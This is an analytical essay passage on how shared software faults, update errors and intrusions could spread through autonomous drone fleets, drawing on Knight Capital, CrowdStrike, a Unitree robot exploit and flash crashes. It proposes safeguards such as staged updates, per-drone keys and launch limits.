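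The closest military example has weak sources. *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* (Loizos, 2025) describes more than a dozen drone boats failing in a US Navy exercise off California in May 2025. The boats used Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their inputs and idled, according to Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post hostile to the company. Idling is a sensible response when a single boat rejects its inputs, but many boats idling together became a hazard to other vessels, and crews spent the night towing them in.

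### Knight Capital

Civilian companies have had failures with much better documented causes. The SEC, the US stock-market regulator, describes one in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. In late July 2012, it installed new software in stages on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work.

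The new software reused a marker that had once switched on an old function, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, programmers had moved the code that signalled to the function that an order was complete, without retesting the function. On 1 August 2012, seven servers handled the marked orders correctly, but the eighth ran the old function, which kept buying and selling because it could no longer detect when an order was complete.

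In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into four million trades and lost more than $460 million. Its computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but they weren't designed as alarms and nobody acted on them. Staff then made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which left the old function active on those too.

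A drone fleet could suffer a similar deployment error. Suppose an update changes the meaning of a command number from "resume attack" to "return to base". Any drone that missed the update would resume its attack when its crew ordered it back to base. Making all the drones identical would prevent this fault but make others more dangerous.

Knight's server could keep trading for as long as it was connected, whereas a drone runs out of bombs. But Knight's staff could disconnect their servers, and an army can't remotely stop a drone that has lost its radio link. An army also can't reverse an attack, while Knight could sell the shares it had bought.

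### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty file that crashed more than eight million Windows computers. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the file was available for only 78 minutes, an average of more than 100,000 crashed computers per minute.

The file listed the signs of an attack that CrowdStrike's software should look for. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the file's format allowed for 21 items of information, but the software on each computer supplied only 20. This did no harm for months because every earlier file accepted any value for the 21st item, so the software never had to read it. The new file required a particular value, so the software tried to read an item that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. The company's tests had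 missed the mismatch because they also accepted any value for that item. An automatic checker approved the file too, because it was wrongly designed to expect that the software would supply all 21 items.

CrowdStrike classed such files as configuration data rather than code and did not release them in stages. An army could easily make the same distinction. It might test new drone software for months yet send every drone a new map or list of protected sites overnight, even though a faulty map can misdirect an attack as badly as faulty code.

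Withdrawing the file protected computers that had not yet received it but didn't repair the others. Ten days passed before CrowdStrike could report that about 99% of the usual number of Windows machines were online. A drone fleet would be smaller, and many of its drones would be switched off in storage, so an update would probably spread more slowly. But each crash could do more harm, because a drone whose flight software crashes may fall on somebody.

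### A flaw that could pass between robots

The Knight and CrowdStrike failures were accidents, but an intruder could spread a fault deliberately, and might not need the central server to do it. In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in several walking robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) explains that an attacker within Bluetooth range could take complete control of a robot, which could then find and take over other Unitree robots nearby without further help.

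This was possible because the affected models shared the same built-in software and relied on encryption keys written into it. NIST's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) records the shared software in the official US list of vulnerabilities, and NIST's *CVE-2025-60250* (2025) lists the built-in keys as a weakness. Anyone who learned the keys from one robot could use them on the rest. The researchers say they first contacted Unitree in May and that it stopped replying in July. On 29 September, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes.

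The researchers' published demonstration only restarted a robot, and IEEE Spectrum reports no outbreak. A well-designed weapon would also have better security than a consumer robot that is set up over Bluetooth. But drones that relay each other's radio messages have to communicate with their neighbours, and an intruder could try to use the same connection.

How far such an intrusion spreads depends on how many other drones each compromised drone infects before it lands or somebody isolates it. Call the average R. If R is below one, a single infected drone leads to an average of 1/(1 − R) infected drones in total, including itself. That is two if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above one, the infection can grow until there are no drones left to infect. If the number of infected drones doubled every ten minutes, one would become 64 in an hour and more than 1,000 in an hour and 40 minutes.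 Short flights and a check of each drone's software after landing can therefore stop an infection, even if they can't prevent the first intrusion.

### Could opposing weapons set each other off?

A fault could also spread from one army to its enemy. Suppose two countries patrol a disputed border with autonomous drones. One drone mistakes a truck for a missile launcher and bombs it. The other country's weapons automatically attack the drone and the base that launched it, and the first country's weapons respond. If each response takes 20 seconds, there could be nine in three minutes, before either government has heard about the first strike. Scharre's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, published in Defense One, calls the worst outcome a "flash war".

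Scharre's analogy is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes. Regulators initially blamed a program that made a very large sale in 20 minutes instead of several hours, and the reaction of other companies' high-speed trading programs. Researchers have disputed this explanation, and in 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. Scharre acknowledges that there were probably several causes. The crash is good evidence that competing programs can make a problem worse faster than people can intervene, but weaker evidence that they can start one by themselves.

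In a wargame that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2020, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players hadn't intended. However, people had to decide how the imaginary machines would behave, so the result depends partly on their assumptions.

One mistaken reaction can provoke another, even between forces on the same side. In 2003, the day after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, another Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it, but nobody died. The exchange ended after one shot, but a person was flying the aircraft, so we can't tell from this case what two autonomous weapons would have done.

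In the best-known case of a person stopping such a chain, a Soviet warning system reported in 1983 that five American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real first strike would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. It is unclear what his superiors would have done if he had reported an attack, but an automatic system would have followed its program.

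Differences between weapons and trading programs make a flash war less likely. A trading program can send thousands of orders a second, but a drone flying at 30 metres per second needs more than five minutes to cover ten kilometres. Drones also run out of ammunition, and governments can decide that an exchange of fire was an accident. Missiles arrive much sooner, and cyber-attacks may involve no delay. The danger is probably greatest where fast weapons face each other at short range during a crisis and are programmed to respond automatically. An extra exchange between drones changes much less if two armies are already fighting a full-scale war.

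Designers can reduce the risk by limiting what a weapon may do automatically. If it can shoot down an incoming missile but needs a person's approval to attack the launcher, its automatic response gives the other side little to retaliate against.

### How much harm can small drones do?

People who think these fears are exaggerated can point out that a malfunctioning small drone, unlike Knight's server, soon stops by itself because it has little fuel and explosive. Whatever goes wrong, the searching drone can drop at most two bombs, and in an hour at 30 metres per second it can fly at most about 108 kilometres. Many cheaper drones destroy themselves in their only attack.

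This argument is strong because it holds even if nobody knows how likely a failure is. But the limit applies to each drone, so a shared fault multiplies it by the number of drones in the air. A thousand searching drones carry 2,000 bombs. If each wrongly dropped bomb killed two people on average, the worst case would be 4,000 deaths in an hour. If crews didn't notice the fault and sent up a second wave, the death toll would double.

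The political damage may depend little on the size of the bomb, as the strike on the empty Latvian oil depot showed. A small warhead also doesn't help an army whose drones all stop working at the start of an enemy offensive.

### Keeping a failure small

**Staged updates** send new software to a few drones first and to the rest only if those work properly. CrowdStrike began doing this with its configuration files after the crash. Staging is good at catching frequent faults but poor at catching rare ones. Suppose ten drones try an update for a week, each flying four sorties a day. If the update makes a drone crash on one sortie in ten, the fault will almost certainly show up on the first day. If it causes a wrong attack on one sortie in 10,000, the week's 280 sorties have only about a 3% chance of revealing it.

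Knight also installed its software in stages, but that didn't help because the old function stayed inactive until the new trading programme began, and nobody confirmed which servers had the new version. Each drone should report its software version before take-off, and the ground station should block the launch of any that is out of date. Mixed fleets also need commands that mean the same thing in both versions.

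**A separate key for each drone** stops an enemy from using the key from a crashed drone to command the others. This is probably the easiest safeguard to justify, since the Unitree flaw shows what happens without it and the extra work is mostly administrative. The ground station still has to store all the keys, so an intruder there could command the whole fleet. Separate keys also don't help if an intruder uses a flaw in the code to bypass the key check. An order to stop every drone at once could carry a signature, as updates do, instead of relying on the separate keys.

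Running different software on different drones limits how many of them one fault can affect. Suppose half the fleet uses one recognition network and half uses another, and each network has an independent one-in-10,000 chance per day of a fault that affects every drone using it. Compared with a fleet that uses a single network, the daily chance that at least half the drones fail roughly doubles, to one in 5,000, but the chance that they all fail on the same day drops from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million.

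The second figure is too optimistic because two networks trained on similar pictures may fail together, as the separately written programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Variety also doubles the testing and gives an intruder two programs to search for flaws. It makes most sense for parts that an army can buy from different suppliers anyway, such as satellite links and recognition networks. For a small run-time monitor, one version with a computer-checked proof may be better than two versions without one.

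**Limits on the number launched** work against both faults and intrusions. If no more than 50 searching drones may fly at once, they can drop at most 100 bombs before anyone can examine the results. The limit should be physical where possible, such as requiring soldiers to load each drone by hand, because an intruder could change a number set in the ground station. These limits are a serious military disadvantage, since armies buy cheap drones partly to overwhelm an enemy's defences, and launching 1,000 in hourly groups of 50 would take 20 hours. A commander might reasonably accept a larger number over the open sea than near a city.

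**Automatic pauses** are modeled on the "circuit breakers" that regulators introduced after the 2010 crash, which halt trading when prices fall too fast. Knight had no such control on the servers that failed. The SEC notes that Knight could have compared the orders leaving those servers with the orders entering them. An army could likewise compare bombs dropped with targets expected. If scouts have reported 12 vehicles and the drones have dropped 30 bombs, the ground station should pause the attack until a person has looked at the pictures.

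The ground station can't count attacks by drones that are out of contact, and its order to pause may not reach them, so each drone needs its own limit, such as one bomb per flight without renewed permission. An army that pauses its drones may also leave its troops exposed, because there is no referee to make the enemy pause too.

An enemy could trigger the pause by putting out decoys so that the drones drop more bombs than expected. A threshold that is too strict will cause needless pauses even without an enemy. On one day in August 2015, circuit breakers on American exchanges halted trading more than 1,000 times. If one rule pauses the entire fleet, it becomes another shared weakness, like the speed limit on Starshield. It would be safer to pause drones in groups of perhaps 50 and stop the rest only if several groups show the same problem.
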